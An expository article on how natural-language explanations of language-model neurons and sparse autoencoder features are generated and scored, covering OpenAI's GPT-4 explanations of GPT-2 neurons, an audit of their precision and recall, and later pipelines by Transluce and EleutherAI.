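# Validity of natural-language explanations automatically generated for neural network features

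## What a generated explanation of a feature claims

A generated explanation of a neural network feature is a short text, usually a phrase or sentence, that a language model writes to describe what a small part of another network represents. A typical example is "References to the 1980s". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these explanations because networks have too many parts for people to examine by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) came with explanations by GPT-4 for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model.

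People tend to reuse a published explanation as a label, without the evidence behind it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, say such explanations might be used for safety assessments, bias detection and model editing, provided that someone can first verify them. Verifying an explanation requires knowing what it asserts, which is less obvious than it looks.

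### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that represents its internal state at that token. A stack of layers updates this list, one layer after another. Every layer contains a feed-forward network, and a neuron is one of the intermediate values that network computes. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron by one column w of a weight matrix. The neuron's activation on a token is σ(h · w), where h is the incoming state and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The neuron fires when its activation is positive.

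Many neurons fire for several different things, which makes them harder to name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and they usually suspect that superposition causes it. In superposition, a network can represent more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few of those things occur at once.

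Bricken and colleagues also argue that a neuron can come to have more than one meaning without superposition. In their example, a network has a single on-off neuron and reads four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the network predicts that kind's token with certainty and spreads its probability evenly over three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the network always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on two kinds.

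A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the common remedy. It is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, the SAE of Bricken and colleagues computes

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ).

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the vectors e and d and the constants b and c. Training reduces the error in rebuilding x and penalises large activations f, so most activations are zero on any given token. Each fᵢ is a feature, which here means a measurable unit, usually an SAE output, that people take to stand for something. Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely, and up to 131,072 in larger runs.

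Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not show what its features represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that the method needs "only unlabelled model activations". *Steering LLMs?* (2026) aptly describes an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels". A researcher trains a linear probe to detect a property chosen beforehand, such as past tense. With an SAE, the researcher gets thousands of detectors and must then find out what they detect.

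### From passages to a sentence

Automatic labelling of units began with images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared each unit of an image network with 1,197 visual concepts that people had outlined in photographs. They took the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, measured how much these overlapped with each concept's outlines, and labelled the unit with the best-matching concept. A unit that detected something missing from the list could not get the right label. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced the list with free text. Its method, MILAN, writes a description from the 15 images that activate a neuron most, so it can describe a neuron that fires on grass near animals but not on grass alone. The paper notes that such images do not completely characterise what the neuron does. MILAN also made obvious mistakes,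 such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

Language models now write the explanations, and the procedure has become routine. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a careful recent example. The researchers run the model over a body of articles and record the feature's activation at every token. They then select up to ten passages with the highest activations, plus up to five from each quartile of the activations above zero. Each passage consists of the target token and at most 32 tokens before it.

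The quartiles matter because a feature's top passages can look much more consistent than the rest. Many projects show only the top passages, which *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) calls the common method. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script and found that 98% of the tokens were Arabic where its activation was above 5, but only 25% were Arabic where it was barely active. A model that saw only the top passages would have no evidence of this difference.

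The next step is to mark the passages, since a feature fires on particular tokens and not on a whole passage. The token with the highest activation is the peak token. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), where a language model judges how consistent features are, the prompt puts the peak span in double square brackets and other tokens above the threshold in guillemets, and leaves the context unmarked. Other projects give the model the tokens together with their activations, as OpenAI's version does according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024).

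A language model, the explainer, then gets the marked passages and a request for one sentence. Feldhus and Kopf illustrate this step with three fragments about a writer's strongest childhood memories, deep appreciation for the power of science, and the most rewarding aspects of a career. The resulting description is "Personal experiences or opinions". That is a fair summary, but "the style of an application essay" and "warm words about one's own life" would also fit. Three passages are not enough to tell which of these the feature tracks, and even thirty from the top of the range may not be.

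The last step is to test the explanation on passages the explainer has not seen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes these from a separate set of articles, using up to 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 random ones on which it does not. A second language model, the scorer, receives the explanation and a passage and predicts whether the feature fires there. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct each score the explanations the other wrote. The study also uses a harder set of up to 50 passages on which the feature stays at zero while a similar feature fires. An explanation that is only roughly right can pass with random passages and fail with these. How far the scores can be trusted is a separate question.

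### When it fires and what it does

An explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" could mean that the feature fires when such years occur in the text (an input claim) or that it makes the model produce or use such years (an output claim). A one-line label seldom makes clear which claim readers may rely on.

In the formula above, the vector e determines when an SAE feature fires, and the direction d determines what the feature contributes to the state that later layers receive. *Steering LLMs?* describes the encoder as the detecting half and the decoder as the generating half. A single phrase may not describe both when a feature fires and what it contributes.

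*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature whose label fits its inputs but not its effect on outputs. The feature fires strongly on the token "primary" and scores 0.82 for its match with inputs, but only about 0.000005 for its effect on outputs. When the researchers turned the feature up to high strength (a procedure known as steering), the model repeated the word "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school" each time. Steering did not make the text more concerned with primary things. A different feature, associated with "hair", had an output score of 0.81 and steered the model into coherent text. The label "primary" is therefore correct as a claim about inputs but a poor guide for choosing a feature to steer with.

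Testing an output claim requires an intervention, which means changing the feature's value while the model runs and observing the output. Huang and colleagues describe a way to do this for neurons. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation, then runs "The year after 2023 is" while forcing the neuron to take the recorded value. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses in this task, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron may still encode years, in the sense that its activation varies with them, but the model is not using it to work out the answer.

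An explanation written from passages where a feature fires is therefore supported, at most, as a claim about the feature's inputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* argues for also writing descriptions from a feature's effects, and finds that these are often more abstract versions of the descriptions drawn from inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also lists predicting the activations of network components and predicting the model's behaviour as separate unsolved problems.

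### Precision, recall and F1

Huang and colleagues define the input claim exactly. They read an explanation E as picking out a set S(E) of inputs, and take it to mean that, for every input q in the test, the neuron fires (a(q) > 0) if and only if q belongs to S(E). The explanation is therefore wrong about any input that fits it without making the neuron fire, or that makes the neuron fire without fitting it.

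Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that make the feature fire. Recall is the share of inputs making the feature fire that fit the explanation. If the feature fires on 40 of 1,000 passages, the explanation fits 50, and 20 passages are in both groups, then precision is 20/50, or 40%, and recall is 20/40, or 50%.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
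| Fits the explanation | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Does not fit | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is 20/50, or 0.40, and recall is 20/40, or 0.50. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.50), or about 0.44. Accuracy is much higher, at 95%, because the explanation and the feature agree on 950 of the 1,000 passages. But the explanation "this feature never fires" would be right on 960, for an accuracy of 96%. Since features fire rarely, any measure that gives credit for all the passages where nothing happens will make a bad explanation look better than it is.

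Precision also depends on the mix of passages in the test, so a precision figure means little without knowing how the testers chose them. In the example, the explanation fits half of the passages where the feature fires and about 3% of the others. On a balanced test of 50 firing and 50 non-firing passages, it would fit about 25 of the firing passages and one or two of the others. Precision would rise to roughly 0.94, even though the explanation and the feature had not changed.

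Terminology varies between papers. Bricken and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of a context, so their "specificity" corresponds to recall as defined here, and their "sensitivity" to precision. For their Arabic feature, recall is 0.81, since 81% of the tokens on which it fires are Arabic, although Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training text. Precision is lower, partly because the feature does not fire on the common prefix "al-", on which another Arabic feature fires instead.

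All of this assumes that one can tell which inputs fit an explanation, but the wording is sometimes ambiguous. Huang and colleagues quote the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark fits. Counting question marks makes the explanation look imprecise for a neuron that fires only on periods, while excluding them makes "sentence-ending punctuation" redundant. The testers have to decide, and the score depends partly on their decision.

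### Plausible and faithful

An explanation can be convincing without being right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasons. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

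They also hold that people can judge only how plausible an explanation is, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without describing how the model works. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with its help, even though the highlighting would reveal nothing about the model's reasons.

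The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is especially important for generated explanations because language models are very good at writing plausible prose. Feldhus and Kopf note that free-text explanations by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful, and that their wording changes with the prompt and the choice of explainer.

Still, features are a somewhat easier case than the model decisions Jacovi and Goldberg were concerned with, where nobody has the true reasoning to compare an explanation with. A feature's activations can be measured, so one can test a claim about which inputs activate it without relying on whether the explanation sounds right to people. The result will rarely be a simple yes or no. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this and called for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which a score such as an F1 of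 0.44 can express.

### Three grades of support

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write that a "feature description is a hypothesis about its behavior." They then rank the evidence that can support such a hypothesis. Slightly simplified, their ranking has three grades.

An explanation may well be true, but it is untested if its only support is the material the explainer used to write it. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label backed only by selected examples of the feature firing as weak evidence. Adding more such examples would help little, because they cannot include cases where the explanation fits but the feature does not fire.

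An explanation is tested on new inputs if someone has used it to predict activations on unseen passages, including passages where the feature does not fire. Near misses, counterexamples and passages that activate similar features make this a much harder test than random negatives do. This grade supports the input claim.

An explanation is tested by intervention when someone changes the feature's value and compares the effect with what the explanation predicts. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the generated text changed in a way consistent with their interpretation of the feature. Such a test supports the explanation's claim about the feature's effect on output, but it does not replace a test on new inputs, because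 a feature can have the predicted effect and still activate on inputs the explanation does not cover.

A successful intervention can also mislead, as Lamsiyah and colleagues show with a small example adapted from an argument by Makelov and colleagues. The model's state has three coordinates, and its output is the sum of the last two. On input A the state is (2, 0, 1) and on input B it is (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the third coordinate accounts for the whole difference. The first coordinate also differs between A and B, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs. Suppose a feature points equally along the first two coordinates. Copying its value from A into B changes the state on B to (1, 1, 0) and the output to 1, as on A. The intervention worked through the second coordinate, which played no part in either original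 run. Failed interventions also need caution, because removing a feature that the model uses may change nothing if several pathways carry the same information.

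## GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons, and an audit of them

On 9 May 2023, Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Each explanation came with a score for how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Later that year, Huang and colleagues looked for errors in 300 of the best-scoring explanations. They found that most were wrong about a good part of what their neurons did, and showed why the scores hadn't reflected these errors.

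### What GPT-4 saw

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first step. The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random 64-token passages from its training data and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. For each neuron they kept the five passages with the highest single activations. (Atkinson and Feucht give the figures as 50,000 passages and the top 20.) GPT-4 received these passages as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on it, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. It answered with a short description, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", an example from The Decoder's news report at the time, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*.

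GPT-4 based its explanations only on tokens from the top of each neuron's activation range. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, adding tokens with lower activations made the scores worse. This supports using only high activations less than it seems to, because the scores also depended heavily on the passages with the highest activations.

### Simulation scoring

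To score an explanation, the team gave it to a second instance of GPT-4, which they called the simulator. The simulator read the explanation and a passage without activations, and estimated the activation on each token. According to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), each estimate was the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gave to each. For example, if it gave "0" a probability of 0.7 and "10" a probability of 0.3, the estimate was 3.

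The simulation score is the correlation between real and simulated activations:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their means. The sums run over all tokens, pooled across all the test passages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relation between them. Doubling every simulated activation or adding a constant to it leaves r unchanged (Chen 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*), so the simulator had to match the pattern of the real activations but not their scale.

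The choice of test passages matters because most neurons fire rarely. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on about one token in 10,000, whenever a text mentions Socrates or Los Angeles. Ten random 64-token passages would have only about a 6% chance of containing such a token, so a test on random text would usually have nothing to detect. OpenAI addressed this problem with a "top-and-random" score, which, according to Huang and colleagues, it computed on five passages containing top activations and five random ones.

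A correlation also treats every token alike, whether or not the neuron matters to the model there. The team had a second score for this, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. In ablation scoring, the experimenter replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and lets GPT-2 carry on. The score is

1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) measures how far GPT-2's next-token predictions move when the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(mean) measures how far they move when the neuron's average activation replaces them. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. The calculation took a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

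Ablation scoring changes the neuron's value, but it does not test claims about how the neuron affects the output. The explanation still only has to predict when the neuron fires. The neuron's effect on the output determines how much each wrong prediction lowers the score.

### Mostly low scores

Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151. OpenAI wrote that "the vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that reached 0.8, which meant that, by GPT-4's scoring, they accounted for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones. Scores also fell in deeper layers, and they fell sharply on models larger than GPT-2 XL, although the method was meant to scale.

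The low scores could mean that GPT-4 was a poor explainer, or that many neurons have no short explanation. OpenAI also hired contractors to write explanations, and theirs were better than GPT-4's. But the human explanations also scored low, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, so a better explainer would have solved only part of the problem. The team worried that an explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that people could not follow, so they also checked the score against human judgement. People preferred the explanations with higher scores.

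A step the team called revision raised the explanations' scores. GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples to an explanation, the team measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation using the results. This was the only step in the procedure that involved looking for text that might fit the explanation without making the neuron fire.

One neuron the team had found shows why this kind of check is needed. It fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a later OpenAI study, reports that an explanation covering every instance of "stop" still got a high score, and concludes that the score "disproportionately depends on recall". A test would expose the mistake only if it included other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop".

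In a re-analysis in October 2026, Chen compared these low scores with those of a rule that ignores the explanations. On a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The data files list each neuron's five top passages first, and the rule predicts the same activity on every token of those five and none in the rest. It averaged 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it never saw the order of the passages. Still, anyone who knows which passages are the top ones can outscore GPT-4 on average without knowing anything else about the neuron.

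The explanations did contain some information about the neurons, though. Chen also gave them to Jev, a newer commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored an average of 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 after Chen shuffled them among the neurons. GPT-4's simulations also had some success at picking out the right tokens within a passage, with an average correlation of 0.143 after Chen removed the differences between passages.

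Bills and his colleagues acknowledged several limits of their work. Some neurons may represent many concepts, or a concept for which people have no word. A neuron that fires on periods might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help track the number of sentences, and their method could not distinguish these functions because it examined only inputs. The explanations described correlations, so even a high-scoring one could fail badly on unfamiliar text. The Decoder also reports a concern that using a stronger model to explain a weaker one requires knowing that the stronger one is trustworthy. OpenAI said there was "a long way to go" before such techniques could reveal dishonesty in a model.

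### Sentences built to catch mistakes

Huang and colleagues chose a sample that favored the explanations. They found about 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%, and drew 300 of them at random. For each neuron they built two sets of sentences, one for each way an explanation can be wrong.

The researchers used the first set to look for words that fit the explanation but do not activate the neuron (Type I errors, which lower precision). They asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or short phrases that fit, and then for a sentence containing each. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", GPT-3.5's list included "grateful", "crucial" and "neglect".

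For the second set, they looked for words that make the neuron fire but don't fit the explanation (Type II errors, which lower recall). They searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 which of these fit the explanation. For "color-related words", the list included "green", "phoenix", "silver" and "grandchildren", and GPT-3.5 picked out the colours.

Because the method now used a language model to evaluate a language model's output, the researchers checked the sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because its input is tokens instead of letters. For these explanations, a short program could sort the sentences instead. The researchers excluded incorrect and ambiguous sentences.

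The explanations tested were the best in the collection. Their average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. As a baseline, the researchers paired explanations with randomly chosen neurons, and the F1 was zero, so GPT-4's explanations were clearly related to their neurons. But on average, more than a third of the words that should have made a neuron fire according to its explanation did not, and the explanation didn't cover half of what did make it fire.

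The mistakes are easier to appreciate in examples from the audit:

| Explanation | Fits, and the neuron fires | Fits, but the neuron does not fire | Does not fit, but the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday", opening a sentence | A sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence about improving a website |
| Color-related words | "violet" | "magenta" | A sentence about opening a bakery |
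| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | "Einstein" | "Stephen Hawking" | A sentence about a software engineer |

Some mistakes had a pattern. The "days of the week" neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it sometimes failed to fire on days without "on" before them. It seems to respond to something like "on" plus a name, which would be hard to infer from five passages full of days of the week. Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, such as "negligible" impact with "drastic" impact. In a manual check of 100 explanations with Type II errors, at least six involved opposites of this kind. Most of the other errors came from a second, unrelated but coherent group of inputs, as one would expect if the neuron is polysemantic.

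Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, although OpenAI had only claimed to explain top activations. An explanation could therefore be right about the strongest activations and still have low recall because it missed faint ones elsewhere. This is a reasonable objection to the recall figure but not to the precision figure, which a threshold of zero improves by counting even the faintest activation on a fitting word as a success. Explanations of spelling and other aspects of form had the highest precision, at 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

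The most awkward result for OpenAI was a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and GPT-4's score. Among these 300 explanations, higher scores did not go with better explanations, so picking the highest-scoring ones from an already high-scoring group is pointless. However, all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within such a narrow range are often weak. An explanation scoring 0.9 may still be better than one scoring 0.1.

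### How a half-wrong explanation gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use a simple case to show how explanations this faulty could score above 0.8. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". On a test made up equally of the two years, the explanation's precision is 0.50. The simulator predicts activity on both years, which is correct for the five top passages because they all contain "2000". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages.

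If a share n of all passages contains "2001", the chance that one random passage does not is 1 − n. The chance that none of the five does is (1 − n)⁵. The test therefore catches the mistake with probability

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

when n is small. If one passage in 100 contains "2001", the probability is 4.9%. If it is one in 1,000, the probability is 0.5%, and the explanation gets a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. Most specific words are rare enough for this to be the normal case.

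Even if the test passages include a token that exposes the mistake, the score may barely drop. Suppose each of the five top passages contains one "2000", on which the neuron fires equally strongly, and exactly one "2001" appears in the random passages. The simulator then predicts activity on six of the 640 tokens and is wrong only about the "2001". The correlation is still 0.91, and it would take three such tokens to bring it below 0.8.

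The argument explains only the missing precision. The top passages are enough to explain the missing recall, because GPT-4 wrote the explanation from the same part of the neuron's range on which OpenAI then tested it. How much these weaknesses of top-and-random sampling affect other scores is a wider question.

### Swapping a neuron's value

To test whether the model uses what a neuron encodes, Huang and colleagues turned to interchange interventions. The experimenter copies a neuron's value from a run on a source prompt s, such as "The year after 2000 is", into a run on a base prompt b, such as "The year after 2023 is". If z is the value of neuron a when the model M runs on s, the explanation "years" predicts that

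τ(M with a = z, run on b) = τ(M run on s)

where τ reads off the answer, here 2001.

The full claim is that this works for every pair of prompts in the task. The task must depend on the concept. The model must also already solve the task perfectly, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the model cannot do it. Passing on one task strongly supports an explanation, but after a failure the neuron might still matter in some other task.

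The year-after prompt was an illustration. For the experiments, the researchers chose concepts such as numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, which together covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations, and wrote two tasks for each concept. For numbers, GPT-2 XL had to convert miles to kilometres in one task and decide whether one year came after another in the other. For locations, it had to name a country's capital in one and the city where a landmark stands in the other. Each task used 256 pairs of prompts.

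They also swapped groups of neurons at once, since a single neuron is unlikely to carry a concept by itself. They ranked neurons by GPT-4's score for an explanation naming the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on up to all of them. For comparison, they swapped equally large groups of random neurons, and groups of neurons whose activations best matched the concept's tokens in the test prompts.

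On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. The explanations did better on numbers, but still far worse than choosing neurons by activation. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so the layer did carry the information, but the explanations did not reliably identify the neurons that carried it. The researchers also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. These explanations are therefore a poor basis for deciding which weights to edit.

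The explanations failed a test of effects on outputs, which Bills and his colleagues had never claimed to describe. But the successful comparison groups were also chosen from activations on inputs alone, so a sufficiently accurate account of what makes each neuron fire would apparently have led to many of the right neurons. The researchers picked those groups using the same prompts as the test, which gave the groups a slight advantage, but the gap was large.

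### Doubts about English and about neurons

After their audit, Huang and colleagues doubted that English is the right medium for explanations. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which can leave an explanation's scope unclear. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food, or only what goes on a pizza. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" might mean words starting with those two letters, or might include every English prefix that negates. A reader could ask a colleague to clarify such a phrase, but can't do that with the 307,200 stored explanations.

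One could train explainers to write a restricted English with fixed meanings, but Huang and colleagues object that readers would then need training to understand it, and that a programming language might serve better at that point. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* went some way in this direction, mainly because measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive. It used a method that writes explanations as token patterns with wildcards. The method takes a passage on which a feature fires, finds the shortest ending that still makes it fire, and checks which tokens in that ending can change with the feature still firing. Such a pattern defines exactly which texts fit it, but patterns can express much less than English. The paper shows one feature whose pattern reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another whose pattern reached only 0.06 and 0.05.

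The second doubt was whether a concept is represented in just a few neurons. Huang and colleagues used a linear probe to predict from one or more neurons whether a text fits an explanation. With one neuron, the probe reached an F1 of 0.60, against 0.29 for a random neuron. With the 16 neurons whose explanations were closest in meaning to the one under test, it reached 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Since random neurons did almost as well, the concept is probably not confined to a few neurons that could be identified by their explanations.

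OpenAI also had evidence for this. Its team looked for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that were easier to explain. Starting from a random direction, they alternated between having GPT-4 explain it and adjusting it to raise the simulation score. Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions in layer 10 reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the team had optimised them for the same score used to evaluate them. Most later projects also moved away from neurons, and explained sparse autoencoder features instead.

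### What later explainers changed

Lee and colleagues first changed the prompt, because they suspected that a number after every token made the text hard to follow. They tried showing the plain passage with a list of its most strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it rose only from 0.121 to 0.124.

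Five of the researchers also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. They gave GPT-4's explanations about 4.4 on average, whichever prompt it used. The raters saw only neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release. For neurons of that kind, GPT-4's explanations had an average simulation score of about 0.23. Having people compare an explanation with a neuron's top passages was evidently a much more lenient test than simulation.

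In October 2024 the interpretability startup Transluce trained models specifically to explain neurons. Choi and colleagues used them to explain all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a more recent chat model. Its neurons can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, so each neuron received two descriptions, one for each sign. The researchers gave the explainer model 10 to 20 of the passages that activated the neuron most strongly, with the active tokens marked by double braces. The model generated 25 candidate descriptions, and the researchers used a simulator to select the best.

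Choosing among many candidate explanations made a large difference. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The list looks odd, but it is much more informative than the vague phrase, which sounds fine beside a page of examples.

A large simulator with a long prompt would have been too slow for this many candidates, so the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly from a description and a passage. They also fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on the best descriptions from earlier rounds of 50 candidates, to help it write good descriptions in fewer attempts. The run cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

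For 100 neurons, the team compared the results with descriptions by a human expert, one of the researchers. The machine's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. Because the simulator had learned from descriptions much like the machine's, Choi and colleagues repeated the test with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator. The averages dropped to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert. The expert, who could see the simulator's scores, had tried about three descriptions per neuron, and the machine had tried 25. OpenAI had found in 2023 that GPT-4 was worse than people at this task, but by late 2024 a cheaper model with many attempts did slightly better, at least by the simulator's scores.

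The 0.61 score and OpenAI's 0.151 can't be compared directly as measures of explanation quality, because the subject model, the passages and the number of attempts all changed. The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 also shows how much the score depends on the simulator alone. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that mean nothing to people, and so give high scores to descriptions that people cannot use.

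Their test also kept the main weakness found in the audit. It used 20 top passages and five random ones, so a rare counterexample still had only five chances to appear, and the probability of catching it was still about 5n. As a result, users of the interface that Transluce built on these descriptions soon found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and the team concluded that the descriptions needed a score based on precision. Other projects had meanwhile moved from simulating activations to yes-or-no tests on whole passages or marked tokens, which took less compute.

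## EleutherAI's explanations of sparse autoencoder features

OpenAI's procedure was already expensive for 307,200 neurons, and sparse autoencoders produce millions of features. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a cheaper procedure using openly available models. In July 2024, it put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more developed version of the procedure. Its explanations did much better than chance at distinguishing passages where a feature fires from random ones. But when EleutherAI researchers replaced the part of the autoencoder that computes the activations with such explanations, the model's predictions became much worse.

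### The pipeline

The team worked mostly with SAEs for two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models over 10 million tokens from the RedPajama-v2 collection, in blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired. In a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never fired in this sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On another collection, closer to the SAE's training text, these figures fell to 1% and 15%. Whether a feature gets a usable explanation therefore depends partly on the text used to record its activations.

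The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received 40 passages of 32 tokens each that activated the feature. Each passage appeared as ordinary text, with delimiters around the active tokens and their activations listed underneath. The prompt also included solved examples, one of which marks "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" and gives the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". With prompts of this length, explaining a million features would cost about $200. The team expected to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text, since a 32-token window cannot show all the text that activates them.

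A better explainer made little difference to scores on detection, a test described below in which guessing scores 0.5. The median score was 0.74 for explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 for those by a human writer. Only the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did clearly worse, at 0.70. The human's explanations had a higher simulation score than Llama 70B's, 0.36 against 0.29, but the human explained only 100 features.

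EleutherAI has since released the code as a library called Delphi, which *automating interpretability with agents* calls the current standard for labelling SAE features. According to its documentation, Delphi uses the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, as its default explainer.

### Narrow and broad explanations

The choice of the 40 passages affects the resulting explanation. For one Gemma feature, the top passages led to an explanation about buffers, as in "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". Passages from the whole activation range led to a broader explanation that added zones, cushions, and the words "buff" and "Buffy". The broader explanation seems less coherent, but it scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one, apparently because the feature responds partly to spelling.

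Sampling more widely can also make an explanation much worse. For another feature, the explainer was given only the top-activating passages and wrote "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved", with details about leftovers and serving. This explanation had a detection score of 0.89. When given passages from the whole activation range, the explainer missed the food pattern and wrote about prepositions, articles and "words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

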